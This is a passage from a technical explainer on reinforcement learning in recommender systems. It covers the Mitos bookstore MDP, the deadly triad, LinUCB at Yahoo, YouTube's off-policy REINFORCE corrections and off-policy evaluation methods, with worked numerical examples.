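They called this shortcut risky for MDPs in general, but gave two reasons why it was safe at Mitos. Customers seldom reached an unrecorded state, and profits varied little between states, so an unrecorded state was unlikely to be very valuable. Neither reason would hold in the electronics shop from their example, where most of the profit from a games console comes from later sales of cartridges. If the console brings in 20 shekels at the sale and 60 in discounted later profit, its state is valued at 80 when the shop has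 a record of the sequence and at 20 when it doesn't. Without that record, a camera worth 50 would look like the better recommendation.

The shortcut would also do badly in a shop whose recommendations change people's habits a lot. Planning ahead is meant to lead customers to purchases they would not otherwise have made, and records from before the recommender contain few examples of those. The system therefore underestimates the value of such sequences, recommends them less, and is slower to collect the data that would correct the error. The randomly chosen items in second and third place on the list partly make up for this.

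### What the tests found

Shani and colleagues needed to see how customers responded to the MDP's recommendations, because a test on old records could not show how well it worked. As they explained in 2002, a system that picks books for long-run profit will predict the next purchase less accurately than one built to predict it.

Shani and colleagues first compared four policies in a simulation. They generated artificial customers from the transition probabilities the system had learned after running at Mitos for almost a year, and measured the profit from each policy.

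| Policy | How it ranks books | Average value in shekels |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | By the solution to the MDP | 118.5 |
| Most likely | By the chance of a purchase | 117.0 |
| Greedy | By the chance of a purchase times the profit | 116.1 |
| Lift | By the chance of a purchase relative to the book's overall popularity | 112.8 |

The optimal policy was bound to score highest in the simulation, apart from sampling error, because the same MDP generated both the policy and the simulated customers. The informative result was the size of its lead over the most-likely policy, which was only 1.3%. Shani and colleagues concluded that a shop could do very well with the predictive model alone.

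The live test suggested a much larger gain. The system randomly assigned each visitor to recommendations from either the MDP or the predictive model. Profit per session was 28% higher in the MDP group, excluding the first purchase because customers made it before seeing any recommendations in their basket. To test whether chance could explain this, Shani and colleagues reshuffled the results between the two groups 10,000 times, and 8% of the reshuffles produced a gap at least as large. They called the result significant, but a one-tailed $p$ of 0.08 misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and a two-tailed test would give roughly 0.16.

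Some of the gap between 1.3% and 28% arises because the two tests measured different things. The simulated value includes profit from books that customers would have bought under any policy and, by the paper's definition, from the book just bought, so any improvement looks small as a percentage. The simulated customers also behaved as the three-book model predicted, so the simulation left out any benefit or harm that the model could not represent. However, the live system drew two of its three recommendations partly at random, which should have reduced its lead.

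Chance could explain most of the rest. If the measured difference is roughly normally distributed, a $p$ of 0.08 implies a standard error of about 20 percentage points. The 95% range then runs from a loss of about 11% to a gain of about 67%, and a true gain of 1.3% is well within it.

The other live figures suggest a gain below 28%. Customers in the MDP group bought 6.8% more items per session, at prices 4% higher on average, which together would raise sales by about 11%. The profit figure leaves out the first purchase, but the item count may include it. If it does, 6.8% more books overall would mean about 14% more after the first, since customers put about two books each in their baskets, and those sales would rise by about 18%. Better profit margins or a few large orders could explain the remainder, but readers can't check this because the owners asked Shani and colleagues not to release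 exact profits or customer numbers. A real improvement seems likely, but I would put little weight on the 28% figure.

Shani and colleagues also wanted to compare the shop with and without recommendations. The owner refused to split customers at random, since some would have seen a different site, but agreed to turn the recommender off for a week. Profit per session that week was 17% lower than in the following week, when the recommender was back on. Shani and colleagues acknowledged that other differences between the two weeks could have caused this. The recommender was off from 19 to 26 March 2003, and the invasion of Iraq began on 20 March, which may well have changed how Israelis shopped. The experiment also only compared having the recommender with having none, so it did not test whether planning ahead beat simple prediction.

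### Three books as a view of a hidden state

Shani and colleagues remarked that their model could be seen as approximating a partially observable MDP by using a fixed window of recent history instead of the full record. At Mitos, the model treated a lifelong reader of poetry and a first-time visitor as the same if their last three purchases matched. The window works well when older purchases add little information beyond the recent ones, which Shani and colleagues thought plausible for many shops.

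*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* later described this early work as confined to "very small-scale settings", with hundreds of items and a few thousand users. That roughly fits the system's test on 116 books, but not its use in the live shop with the full catalogue.

Short histories also contain little information about a user's personal taste, and adding more customers would not fix this. *Fusing Similarity Models with Markov Chains for Sparse Sequential Recommendation* (2016) gives the example of someone who has just bought a laptop. The purchase is a good reason to recommend a laptop backpack, but it gives little indication of which kind this person would like.

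## 2007 to 2016: hand-made features and one-step methods

At Mitos, Shani and colleagues had to choose rules for blending the table's rows so that customers with similar histories could share data. Many later systems had no rows and instead computed their estimates from features, which are numbers that describe each user, such as the days since the last visit or the share of clicks that went to sport. Some kept the MDP and estimated a user's long-run value as a weighted sum of the features. Others dropped the transitions and chose each item for its immediate reward.

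### Value as a weighted sum

Let $x(s)$ be the list of $d$ features for a user in state $s$. The estimated value is

$$\hat V(s) = w_1 x_1(s) + w_2 x_2(s) + \dots + w_d x_d(s)$$

The service stores only the $d$ weights, however many states there are. This is function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula that uses the same few parameters for many states. A table is the special case with one feature per state.

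Temporal-difference learning adjusts the weights after every step:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \big[\, r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s) \,\big]\, x(s)$$

The term in brackets is the same kind of error that tabular Q-learning corrects. Multiplying it by the features changes each weight in proportion to its feature's value.

Suppose a user has features $(1, 0.5)$, where the first is a constant shared by all users and the second is the fraction of recent days on which the user visited. With weights $(0.2, 0.4)$, the estimated value is 0.4. The user yields a reward of 1 and moves to a state with an estimated value of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the new estimate is $1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1.45$, so the error is 1.05. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.105 and the second by half as much, giving $(0.305, 0.4525)$. The estimate for the user's original state is now about 0.53.

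The update also changes the estimates for other users. Someone who visits every day has features $(1, 1)$, and their estimated value has risen from 0.6 to about 0.76, although the service has no new data about them. Because each update applies to many users, the method needs much less data than a table. This sharing is also the main risk, because it helps only if users with similar features have similar prospects.

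The designer decides which users count as similar by choosing the features, but a weighted sum of those features can't capture how the effect of one depends on another. A week without a visit is a bad sign in someone who used to come daily and means little in someone who comes once a month. No pair of weights on "days since last visit" and "usual visits per month" can represent this. The designer has to notice the problem and add a third feature, such as the product of the two.

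### Learning the features from ratings

Hand-made features capture little of a person's taste, such as which kind of laptop backpack they would like. Matrix factorisation learns taste from ratings. It gives each user $u$ a vector $p_u$ and each item $i$ a vector $q_i$, and predicts the rating by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Training adjusts all the vectors together to reduce the squared error on the known ratings. With half a million users and 20,000 films, there are 10 billion possible ratings, but vectors of length 50 contain only 26 million numbers.

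Some entries of a film's vector may match recognisable qualities, such as depth of character development or quirkiness, while others have no obvious meaning (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009, *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*). The same paper reports that the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings, had shown matrix factorisation to be better than nearest-neighbour techniques, which work from the ratings of similar users or items. According to Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, nearest-neighbour techniques had dominated the field until then.

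A service can use the learned user vector as part of its state representation. The vector is fitted to predict responses, so it meets the first condition for a good summary fairly well. It isn't fitted to meet the second condition, which is to predict how a recommendation will change the user. Koren and colleagues' models can include changes in taste over time, but they still don't show which changes the recommendations caused.

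### How an estimate can run away

Value estimates can grow without limit when states share weights, even in a tiny problem, whereas estimates stored in a table do not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains this with an example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997. The example has two states and one feature, which equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. With a single weight $w$, the estimated values are $w$ and $2w$. The first state leads to the second. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero, and $w = 0$ represents them exactly.

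Suppose $w$ starts at 10 and the service updates only the first state. Its estimate is 10 and its target is $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, so the update raises $w$. But this also raises the estimate for the second state, which moves the target further away. Each update does the following:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(\gamma \cdot 2w - w) = \big[\,1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\,\big]\, w$$

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, this multiplies $w$ by 1.08 at each update. After 100 updates, $w$ is about 22,000. A smaller step size only slows the growth. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls zero a repelling equilibrium in a similar example, because the updates push any other weight away from it.

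Updates to the second state would reduce the weight. If users who reach that state stay there, its target is $0.9 \times 2w$, which is below its estimate of $2w$, and each update multiplies $w$ by 0.96. It takes two of these to offset one update of the first state, because $1.08 \times 0.96$ is still above 1. A service that learns about its current policy from the users it is serving will get plenty of them, because those users spend most of their time in the second state. A service that learns from an old recommender's logs might get too few if the old system rarely made the recommendation that the new policy would make in the second state.

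The runaway needs three ingredients, which researchers call the deadly triad:

- function approximation, so that raising one estimate raises another;
- bootstrapping, which means using the current estimate for the next state as part of the target;
- off-policy data, which come from a different policy from the one the service is trying to value.

Designers of recommenders have good reasons to combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. They have too many states for a table, they can't wait months to observe each user's actual total reward, and most of their data come from earlier recommenders.

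It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Deep Q-learning, which replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, combines all three ingredients, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Van Hasselt's team trained variants of it on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings for each game. No true value could exceed 100, but with the plain Q-learning target, 61% of runs produced estimates above that limit, and estimates often passed a million. They usually came back down, and none grew without bound. The programs played the games while they learned, so they could collect the data that corrects an inflated estimate, which a service that trains only on old logs cannot do.

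### Dropping the transitions

Setting the discount factor to zero turns the problem into a contextual bandit and removes the danger, because the target is then just the observed reward.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, used a contextual bandit to choose the main story in the most prominent panel of Yahoo's front page. Human editors refreshed the pool of articles every hour, and many visitors were new. The system therefore had to learn quickly which visitors would click on which articles, and it could learn about an article only by showing it. A simple method, ε-greedy, shows a random article on a small fraction of visits and the best-looking one on the rest. Its random trials are as likely to go to clearly poor articles as to ones that might turn out well.

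Li and colleagues' algorithm, LinUCB, directs its trials to articles whose appeal is still uncertain. For each article $a$ it keeps a $d \times d$ matrix $A_a$ and a list of $d$ numbers $b_a$, and works as follows:

1. When an article is new, set $A_a$ to the identity matrix and $b_a$ to zeros.
2. When a user arrives with features $x$, estimate each article's weights as $\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$. This is ridge regression, a fit that keeps the weights close to zero when there is little data.
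3. Score each article by its predicted click rate plus a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\theta_a^\top x + c\,\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}$$

4. Show the article with the highest score. Record $r = 1$ for a click and $r = 0$ otherwise.
5. For that article only, add $x x^\top$ to $A_a$ and $r x$ to $b_a$.

The constant $c$ sets how much the system explores. Suppose it is 0.5, politics readers have features $(1, 0)$, and sports readers have features $(0, 1)$. The system has shown an article to 99 politics readers, who clicked 10 times, and to three sports readers, who never clicked. The diagonal entries of $A_a$ are then 100 and 4. The article's score is $0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$ for a politics reader and $0 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for a sports reader. If another article scores 0.2 for both groups, the system shows that one to politics readers and this one to sports readers. If three more sports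 readers didn't click, this article's score for sports readers would fall below 0.2, and the system would show them the other article instead.

In this version each article has its own weights, so the system starts with no information about a new article. Li and colleagues also built a hybrid version, which adds 36 weights that all the articles share, so clicks on one story about politics help predict clicks on another.

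### The Yahoo test

Yahoo had over a thousand facts about each user, covering age, gender, location and past behaviour on its sites. Li and colleagues reduced them to six numbers. Five measured how strongly the user belonged to each of five groups with similar reading tastes, and the sixth was a constant. They kept the list short partly to limit how much data the system had to store and retrieve for each user.

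Li and colleagues tested the algorithms on logs instead of live visitors. In May 2009, Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles on a random portion of visits. They tuned each algorithm on 4.7 million of these visits from 1 May, then tested it on about 36 million from 3 to 9 May. The test replays the log one visit at a time. If the algorithm picks the article the visitor saw, the test counts the result and the algorithm learns from it. Otherwise, the test skips the visit.

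The table gives click rates relative to showing articles at random, measured on visits where the system shows its current best guess. The system learns from a separate set of visits. In the last column, the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data.

| Method | All data | 1% of data |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, no features | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| Uncertainty bonus, no features | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| Uncertainty bonus, a separate copy for each of the five groups | 1.781 | 1.398 |
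| ε-greedy, with features | 1.769 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB, separate weights for each article | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, hybrid | 1.730 | 1.482 |

The paper's main result is a 12.5% gain, from 1.596 to 1.795. Most of the gain comes from the features rather than LinUCB's exploration, since ε-greedy with the same features gained 10.8%. Assigning each visitor to one of five groups did almost as well as LinUCB. The uncertainty bonus and the shared weights matter more when data are scarce. With 1% of the data, the hybrid version beat the ε-greedy baseline by 20%.

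### What a one-step method gains and misses

Bandits need less data than an MDP because they have fewer parameters to estimate. LinUCB with separate weights for each article learns six numbers per article and no transition probabilities. For a fixed set of $K$ articles, Li and colleagues give a bound on the total clicks lost over $T$ visits that grows roughly as $\sqrt{KdT}$, if click rates are linear in the $d$ features. The bound does not depend on the number of possible user states.

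Bandits are also much easier to test offline. If the logged articles were chosen uniformly at random from $K$ candidates, replay keeps about one visit in $K$ whichever articles the algorithm picks, so the kept visits are a fair sample of those it would have seen live. With 20 articles, 36 million visits leave about 1.8 million. Replay is impractical for a policy that plans over a user's whole history, because every recommendation in that history has to match the log. For a user with five visits, the chance of that is one in 3.2 million.

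Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, compared replayed click rates with live ones. For a fixed policy, the two were very close each day. For learning algorithms, they divided the replayed rate by the live rate to check whether the ratio was the same across algorithms on the same day. A regression slope of 1 would suggest agreement. The slope was 1.019 when they compared a policy that served everyone the most popular article with one that served the most popular article within each age and gender group. For a fully personalised policy, it was 1.113. They attribute the difference to Yahoo's business rules and practical delays, and conclude that the replay compares algorithms reliably. But an 11% error between a simple policy and a personalised one would be nearly as large as LinUCB's whole advantage.

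The replay is fair only if each visit is independent of the others, but real users come back. Li and colleagues expected people to become less likely to click on an article the more often they had seen it, an effect that would barely appear in a log of randomly chosen articles. They therefore counted consecutive views of the same article as one. In MDP terms, showing an article changed the user's state, and the correction removed the effect from the measurements.

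A bandit's features can include a user's past, but the bandit doesn't account for how today's choice affects tomorrow's features. Afsar and colleagues excluded bandits from their survey for this reason. In the clickbait example, a bandit still shows clickbait to everyone, even if its features identify exactly who is engaged and who is bored.

### Early attempts to keep the long run

In 2007 Nima Taghipour, Ahmad Kardan and Saeed Shiry Ghidary applied Q-learning to recommending pages on a website. Their state held the last few pages the visitor had opened and the last few the system had recommended, so unlike the state at Mitos, it could show that a visitor was ignoring recommendations. They trained the system on logged browsing sessions and rewarded it when the visitor later opened a recommended page. Since those visitors had never seen the recommendations, the reward measured how well the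 system predicted which pages they would open, not how much its recommendations influenced them. The method still used a table, so the lists of recent pages had to stay short.

Researchers at the software company Adobe combined long-run planning with function approximation, starting with advertising. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues review this work in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020). They object that bandits treat every visit as if it came from a new person. Clicks per visit, the usual measure of success, has the same fault, so they proposed lifetime value, which they define as clicks per visitor. Suppose one policy brings 100 people to a car maker's site once each and gets 10 clicks, and another brings the same 100 people four times each and gets 20. The first has the better rate per visit, 10% against 5%, but the second gets twice as many clicks per visitor.

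To optimise lifetime value they used fitted Q iteration. It starts with a separate model for each offer that predicts an immediate click from the user's features. They used random forests, which average many decision trees. For every logged visit, the method then computes a new target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a} Q_a(x')$$

where $x'$ holds the user's features at the next visit. It trains new forests to predict these targets and repeats the process, looking one visit further ahead each round. All three ingredients of the deadly triad are present, and the results did oscillate from round to round. Theocharous and colleagues dealt with this by testing the policy from each round on separate data and keeping the best.

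They had data from two banks that showed offers on their websites. One had seven offers and about 200,000 visits, about 20,000 of them from users who saw random offers. The other had 12 offers and 4 million visits, including 250,000 with random offers. To estimate how well a new policy would perform, they reweighted the clicks of users who had seen random offers, giving more weight to users whose offers matched what the new policy would have shown. With seven offers, and a policy that shows its favourite 90% of the time, each visit where the user saw the favourite multiplies that user's weight by $0.9 \times 7 = 6.3$. Three such visits in a row give a weight of 250, so a few users can dominate the estimate, which is why they reported lower bounds on performance.

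On both data sets, the myopic policy got more clicks per visit and the long-run policy got more clicks per visitor. This is encouraging and shows that the two objectives lead to different policies, but the evidence is limited. Only about 5% of visits were return visits, which left little long-run behaviour to learn from, and the comparison used only logged data. The comparison does not show how much a bank would gain from switching to the long-run policy.

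### A few hidden types

A latent bandit assumes that a user's behaviour depends on a hidden state with only a few possible values, such as the user's type. The service learns from its logs how each type responds to each item, then works out a new user's type from their responses. In *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (2020), Hong, Kveton and colleagues trace the model to 2014 work by Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and Shie Mannor, and extend it to users whose type changes over time.

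The method keeps a belief, which is a probability for each user type. Before each recommendation, it draws a type at random according to the belief and shows the best item for that type, a technique called Thompson sampling. It then updates the belief from the user's response. In the example of Alice and Bob, one click on politics raised the belief that the user is like Alice to 0.86, so the method would next show politics with probability 0.86 and the other item otherwise. A second click on politics would raise the belief to 0.97. If each user has a one-in-ten chance of switching type between visits, the belief after the first click is 0.79 instead of 0.86. This added uncertainty lets the system detect when a user's interests have changed.

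This takes far less data per user than learning each person's response to every item, and avoids the computation needed to plan over beliefs. The models of each type learned from the logs may be rough, so Hong and colleagues also describe a version that tracks many possible models and gives more weight to those that predict the user's responses well.

The saving depends on the assumption that recommendations do not affect the hidden state, which is why Hong and colleagues describe their model as a special case of a POMDP. Users may switch type, but the probability of a switch does not depend on what the service shows them. The model therefore cannot represent a politics article that makes Bob more interested in politics, or clickbait that bores an engaged user.

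## From 2016: neural networks learn a user state from logged data

Earlier recommenders described a user by a few recent items or by features that engineers chose. A recurrent neural network instead learns the description from logged data. Balázs Hidasi and colleagues published such a recommender in 2016. *Contrastive State Augmentations for Reinforcement Learning-Based Recommender Systems* (Ren, Ren and colleagues, 2023) credits them with introducing the approach to recommendation within a browsing session.

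### A fixed vector for a history of any length

The network keeps a vector of numbers for each user and updates it at each event:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ describes the latest event, such as the video the user has just watched. The function $f$ is the same at every step, so histories of 5 and 5,000 events both become vectors of the same length. Training adjusts the parameters of $f$ to make the vector more useful for choosing recommendations.

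Suppose the vector has two entries, one for politics and one for sport. At each click, the update keeps 80% of the old vector and adds 0.5 to the entry for the topic the user clicked. A new user starts at $(0, 0)$. Clicks on politics, sport and politics give $(0.5, 0)$, then $(0.4, 0.5)$, then $(0.82, 0.4)$. The same clicks in the order sport, politics, politics give $(0.9, 0.32)$, so the vector depends on the order of the clicks, unlike a count of clicks per topic. In a real network, the entries rarely have such clear meanings, and how much the network keeps and adds depends on the current vector and the new item.

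The next vector depends only on the current one and the new event. If the current vector predicts the user's response to every possible recommendation as well as the full history does, it also predicts its own next value as well as the full history does. The vector then meets both conditions for a good summary and can serve as the state of an MDP. The design does not ensure that it predicts responses this well, which is why Subramanian and colleagues warned that ordinary recurrent networks come without a guarantee.

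The vector also helps with histories that never repeat, because similar histories usually produce similar vectors. Data from one user therefore changes the service's estimates for users with similar histories.

### Deep Q-learning for news

Some early neural recommenders still used hand-made states. *DRN* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied deep Q-learning to a commercial news app. Its state had 2,065 numbers that described what the user had clicked on in the past hour, six hours, day, week and year, plus 32 for context such as the time of day. A neural network estimated an article's action value from these numbers and the article's features. Unlike a weighted sum, the network could learn by itself how the effect of one feature depends on another.

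Zheng and colleagues give the example of Mike, who is equally likely to click on a thunderstorm alert and on a story about the basketball player Kobe Bryant. After the alert he needs no more news about the storm, but after the basketball story he will probably read more about basketball. A recommender that maximizes only the next click would rank the two equally, while one that also counts later clicks would show him the basketball story.

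The training target was the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next article. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the system used one set of network weights to choose the next article and another to estimate its value. The discount factor was only 0.4, so a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.16. The reward was mostly clicks, plus a small bonus based on how actively the user had been returning to the app.

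Zheng and colleagues tested ten methods for a month, dividing 64,610 users evenly among them. Their network had a click rate of 1.00% when it considered only the immediate reward and 1.11% when it also considered future reward. Logistic regression, a standard click predictor, had 0.59%. The 11% relative gain from considering future reward is encouraging, but each method had only about 6,500 users and they reported no margins of error. Adding the bonus for returning users lowered the click rate to 0.89%. The full system, which also explored by testing slightly altered copies of its network, reached 1.13%.

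### YouTube's recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube recommender that learns a user state as well as a policy. The paper treats the service's billions of users as "unique at any point in time", which rules out a table of user states.

Their network updates the user's vector as follows:

$$s_{t+1} = z_t \odot \tanh(s_t) + i_t \odot \tanh(W u_t)$$

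The vector $u_t$ represents the latest video, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $\tanh$ keeps every entry between −1 and 1. The vectors $z_t$ and $i_t$ are gates with entries between 0 and 1. $z_t$ sets how much of each old entry to keep, and $i_t$ sets how much the new video adds. The network computes both gates from the current vector and the video, so it can learn to keep some facts about a user for longer than others. The network also takes the page, the device and the time as inputs.

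Each video $a$ has a second learned vector, $v_a$. The policy recommends it with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\,s \cdot v_a}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\,s \cdot v_{a'}}}$$

This formula is called a softmax. If a user's vector gives three videos scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. YouTube has millions of videos, so the sum in the denominator is too slow to compute for every user. During training, Chen and colleagues estimate it from a sample of videos. When serving users, they run a fast search for the videos with the highest scores and ignore the rest.

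To train the policy they use REINFORCE, which adjusts the probabilities directly instead of first estimating action values. For each logged recommendation, it changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$R_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction of change in $\theta$ that most quickly raises the log-probability of the video the user saw. $R_t$ is the discounted reward over the next 4 to 10 hours. Training therefore makes videos that led to a lot of watching more likely and the others less likely. Chen and colleagues preferred REINFORCE to Q-learning because value estimates can become unstable under function approximation. REINFORCE takes $R_t$ from the log instead of from the network's own estimates, so its training target can't diverge as those estimates change.

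### Correcting for what earlier recommenders showed

REINFORCE assumes that the logged recommendations came from the policy it is improving, but YouTube's logs came from older versions of that policy and from other recommenders on the site. Chen and colleagues show why this matters with an example of ten items, where item $i$ gives a reward of $i$. The logging policy shows item $i$ with probability $(11-i)/55$, so it shows the worst item about 18% of the time and the best less than 2% of the time, for an average reward of 4.0.

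Without correction, the learner ends up choosing each item with a probability proportional to its reward times how often it appears in the log:

$$\pi(i) = \frac{i\,(11-i)}{220}$$

Items 5 and 6 have the highest probabilities, at 13.6% each. Item 10 gets 4.5%, the same as item 1, because its reward is ten times as large but it appears a tenth as often. The average reward is 5.5, which is better than the logging policy's 4.0 but far below the maximum of 10.

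The remedy is to multiply each update by an importance weight, $\pi(a \mid s)/\beta(a \mid s)$, where $\pi$ and $\beta$ are the probabilities that the new policy and the logging policy, respectively, would show the item. If the new policy gives all ten items a probability of 0.1, each logged view of item 10 has a weight of 5.5 and each view of item 1 has a weight of 0.55. The weights cancel the imbalance in the log, and the learner converges to always showing item 10. This works only for items that the logging policy sometimes shows, because an item that never appears in the log has no updates to weight.

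YouTube had no record of $\beta$, because many recommenders had contributed to the logs and some always showed the same item in a given situation. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated $\beta$ by training a second softmax on the same user vector to predict which video the old systems would have shown. They prevented this training from changing the user vector.

An exact correction for a whole session multiplies the weights for all its steps. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 recommendations, the product is $2^{20}$, or about a million. If it is half as likely each time, the product is about one millionth. A few sessions would then determine almost the whole update, and the result would depend heavily on which sessions happened to be logged.

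Chen and colleagues therefore keep only the weight for the current recommendation and cap it at $e^3$, or about 20. This makes the updates much more stable but introduces bias. $R_t$ still comes from sessions in which the old recommenders chose all the later recommendations, so each update improves one recommendation assuming the old recommenders will choose the rest. That amounts to one improvement step of policy iteration, so repeated rounds of logging and retraining can still improve whole sequences. The bias is small when the new policy stays close to the old ones.

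### Recommending a page of videos

Users see a page of recommendations, but the policy described so far is designed to choose a single video. Suppose two videos are worth 10 and 9, and eight others are worth 1 each. A policy trained to make one choice puts nearly all its probability on the video worth 10 and barely distinguishes the one worth 9 from the rest, so it doesn't help fill the second place on the page.

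Chen and colleagues treat a page as $K$ independent draws from the policy, with duplicates removed. The probability that a video appears is then

$$\alpha(a \mid s) = 1 - \big(1 - \pi(a \mid s)\big)^K$$

Training on this probability instead of $\pi$ multiplies each update by $K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$. With $K = 16$, this factor is 13.8 for a video whose probability in a single draw is 0.01, 3.3 at 0.1, and 0.08 at 0.3. At 0.3 the video already has a 99.7% chance of appearing on the page, so raising its probability further would gain little, and the small factor leaves more probability for other good videos.

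The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video on the page and that a video's return does not depend on the others shown. The shop at Mitos made a similar independence assumption about its lists of three books. (SlateQ, a method that Google researchers published in 2019, models how items on a page compete for the user's choice.)

### What the live tests measured

Chen and colleagues tested each change on YouTube users over several days. Their system was one of many that proposed candidate videos, and a separate model ranked the candidates before users saw them.

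| Change | Compared with | Effect on time spent watching |
|---|---|---|
| Serving some random choices and training on the results | Always showing the most likely videos | +0.07% |
| Importance weights | No correction | No significant change |
| Page correction with $K = 16$ | Importance weights alone | +0.85% |
| $K = 1$ | $K = 16$ | −0.66% |
| $K = 2$ | $K = 16$ | −0.35% |
| Raising the cap on weights from about 20 to about 148 | Cap of about 20 | −0.52% |

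With importance weights, the share of proposals from outside the most popular videos nearly tripled, and users watched 0.53% more videos, although not for longer. In the last row, less biased weights made the recommendations worse, which supports the decision to accept bias. Each successful change became part of the system that produced data for later tests, so the gains can't simply be added up.

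In every test, both groups used the same reward, summed over the same period of 4 to 10 hours. The results therefore show that correcting for biased logs and planning for a whole page helped, but not how much YouTube gained from considering later rewards, because no group ignored them.

### What the learned vector misses

In principle, a recurrent network can preserve an event forever. In *Recency Dropout for Recurrent Recommender Systems*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2022) examined how much a REINFORCE recommender of this type used older events. It gave about 6% of its probability to items from the same provider as the user's latest item, but less than 2% to items from the same provider as an item more than 100 steps back. They call this recency bias.

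One cause is the vanishing gradient, a problem in training recurrent networks. Training determines how an early event should have changed the vector by passing an error signal back through every later update, and each update usually shrinks the signal. If each one multiplies it by 0.95, only 0.6% is left after 100 steps, so the network gets very little information about which old events are worth keeping.

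The training task also favours recent events. In the platform's logs, two consecutive items came from the same topic 30% of the time, even though there were 10,000 topics, so the latest item is a strong clue to the next one. In a simulation by Chang and colleagues, the next item depended only on the latest item, and their network correctly concentrated its predictions on the latest topic. A network with a perfect memory would still have learned to do this, so better memory alone would not remove the bias.

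Their remedy hides a random number of the latest items during training, from zero to nine, so the network has to use older ones. The network gets the full history when the system serves users. In a four-week test on a platform with billions of users, a measure of overall enjoyment rose by 0.12% and the number of daily users rose by 0.05% (95% confidence interval 0.00% to 0.09%). Both effects grew during the test. Chang and colleagues suggest that users were changing in response to the new recommendations, which a one-step model would leave out.

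On a service for short items, Chang and colleagues hid up to 99 of the latest ones. Enjoyment rose by 0.56%, and the number of daily users with more than two hours of activity rose by 2.95%. The researchers count these increases as a better experience, although people can spend more time on a service without being more satisfied.

YouTube's network leaves recommendations that earned no reward out of the user vector, because Chen and colleagues assume that users mostly don't notice them. A user who has scrolled past 20 clickbait videos therefore has the same vector as one who never saw them, if the rest of their histories match. The state at Mitos also left out unrewarded recommendations.

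Some users may have histories unlike any in the logs. The network still produces a vector for them, but the values it assigns to that vector may be badly wrong. Ren and colleagues create slightly altered copies of logged states and train the network to give them similar values, because a small change in a history should not greatly change its value. They also train it to place altered copies of the same history close together and different histories further apart. Both methods help with histories that differ slightly from the logged ones, but they help less with histories that are very different.

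### Does the choice of network matter?

*EasyRL4Rec* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compares five ways to turn a user's history into a state, using data from a short-video app. A recurrent network achieved the highest total reward, 19.1 per simulated user. Averaging the vectors of past items came second at 18.9, and the lowest score was 18.6. Yu and colleagues conclude that the choice of method has little effect.

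That conclusion may not carry over to real users. The simulation gave each pair of user and video a fixed reward, taken from the data or from a matrix factorisation model, and the user could leave after too much repetition. Recommendations did not change users' tastes, so a state that tracks changing tastes had little chance to improve the results.

*On Causally Disentangled State Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems* (Wang, Chen and Yao, 2024) proposes a method for deciding which parts of the user state to keep. The method keeps the entries that recommendations directly affect, such as the user's recent browsing, and the entries that influence those, such as age. It treats everything else as noise when choosing a policy. It suits long-run recommendation better than click prediction does, because it looks for the effects of recommendations. But it assumes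 that no unobserved factor influences both the recommendations and the state, and a user's motives or mood could easily influence both.

Bai, Guan and Wang acknowledge in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation* that a recommender can't observe its users' states. They train one recurrent network to represent the user and another to represent the information available to the recommender. Both networks read the same clicks, so each would still represent two users identically if they clicked on the same three articles for different reasons.

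### Judging a policy before deployment

Operators of a service want to know whether a new policy is better before they show its results to millions of people, but the log records responses only to what the old policy showed. Replaying the log, as Li and colleagues did at Yahoo, is impractical for long sessions. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates the new policy's reward from the old policy's log.

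Suppose the log has 100 visits. The old recommender showed item A on 80 of them and item B on 20, and ten of those who saw B clicked. The new policy would always show B. There are three common ways to estimate its click rate:

- The direct method trains a model of user behaviour and asks what it predicts. If the model gives B a click rate of 0.4, the estimate is 0.4.
- Importance sampling weights the logged rewards. The old policy showed B with probability 0.2 and the new one shows it with probability 1, so each click on B counts five times. The estimate is $5 \times 10/100 = 0.5$.
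- The doubly robust method starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with the weighted errors. The model expected eight clicks from the 20 visitors who saw B, and there were ten. The estimate is $0.4 + 5 \times (10-8)/100 = 0.5$.

If the service wrongly believes that the old policy showed B 25% of the time, the weight falls from 5 to 4. Importance sampling then gives 0.40, and the doubly robust estimate is 0.48. If the model had correctly predicted ten clicks, there would be no errors to weight, and the doubly robust estimate would still be 0.5. The method is called doubly robust because it is roughly unbiased if either the model or the logging probabilities are accurate.

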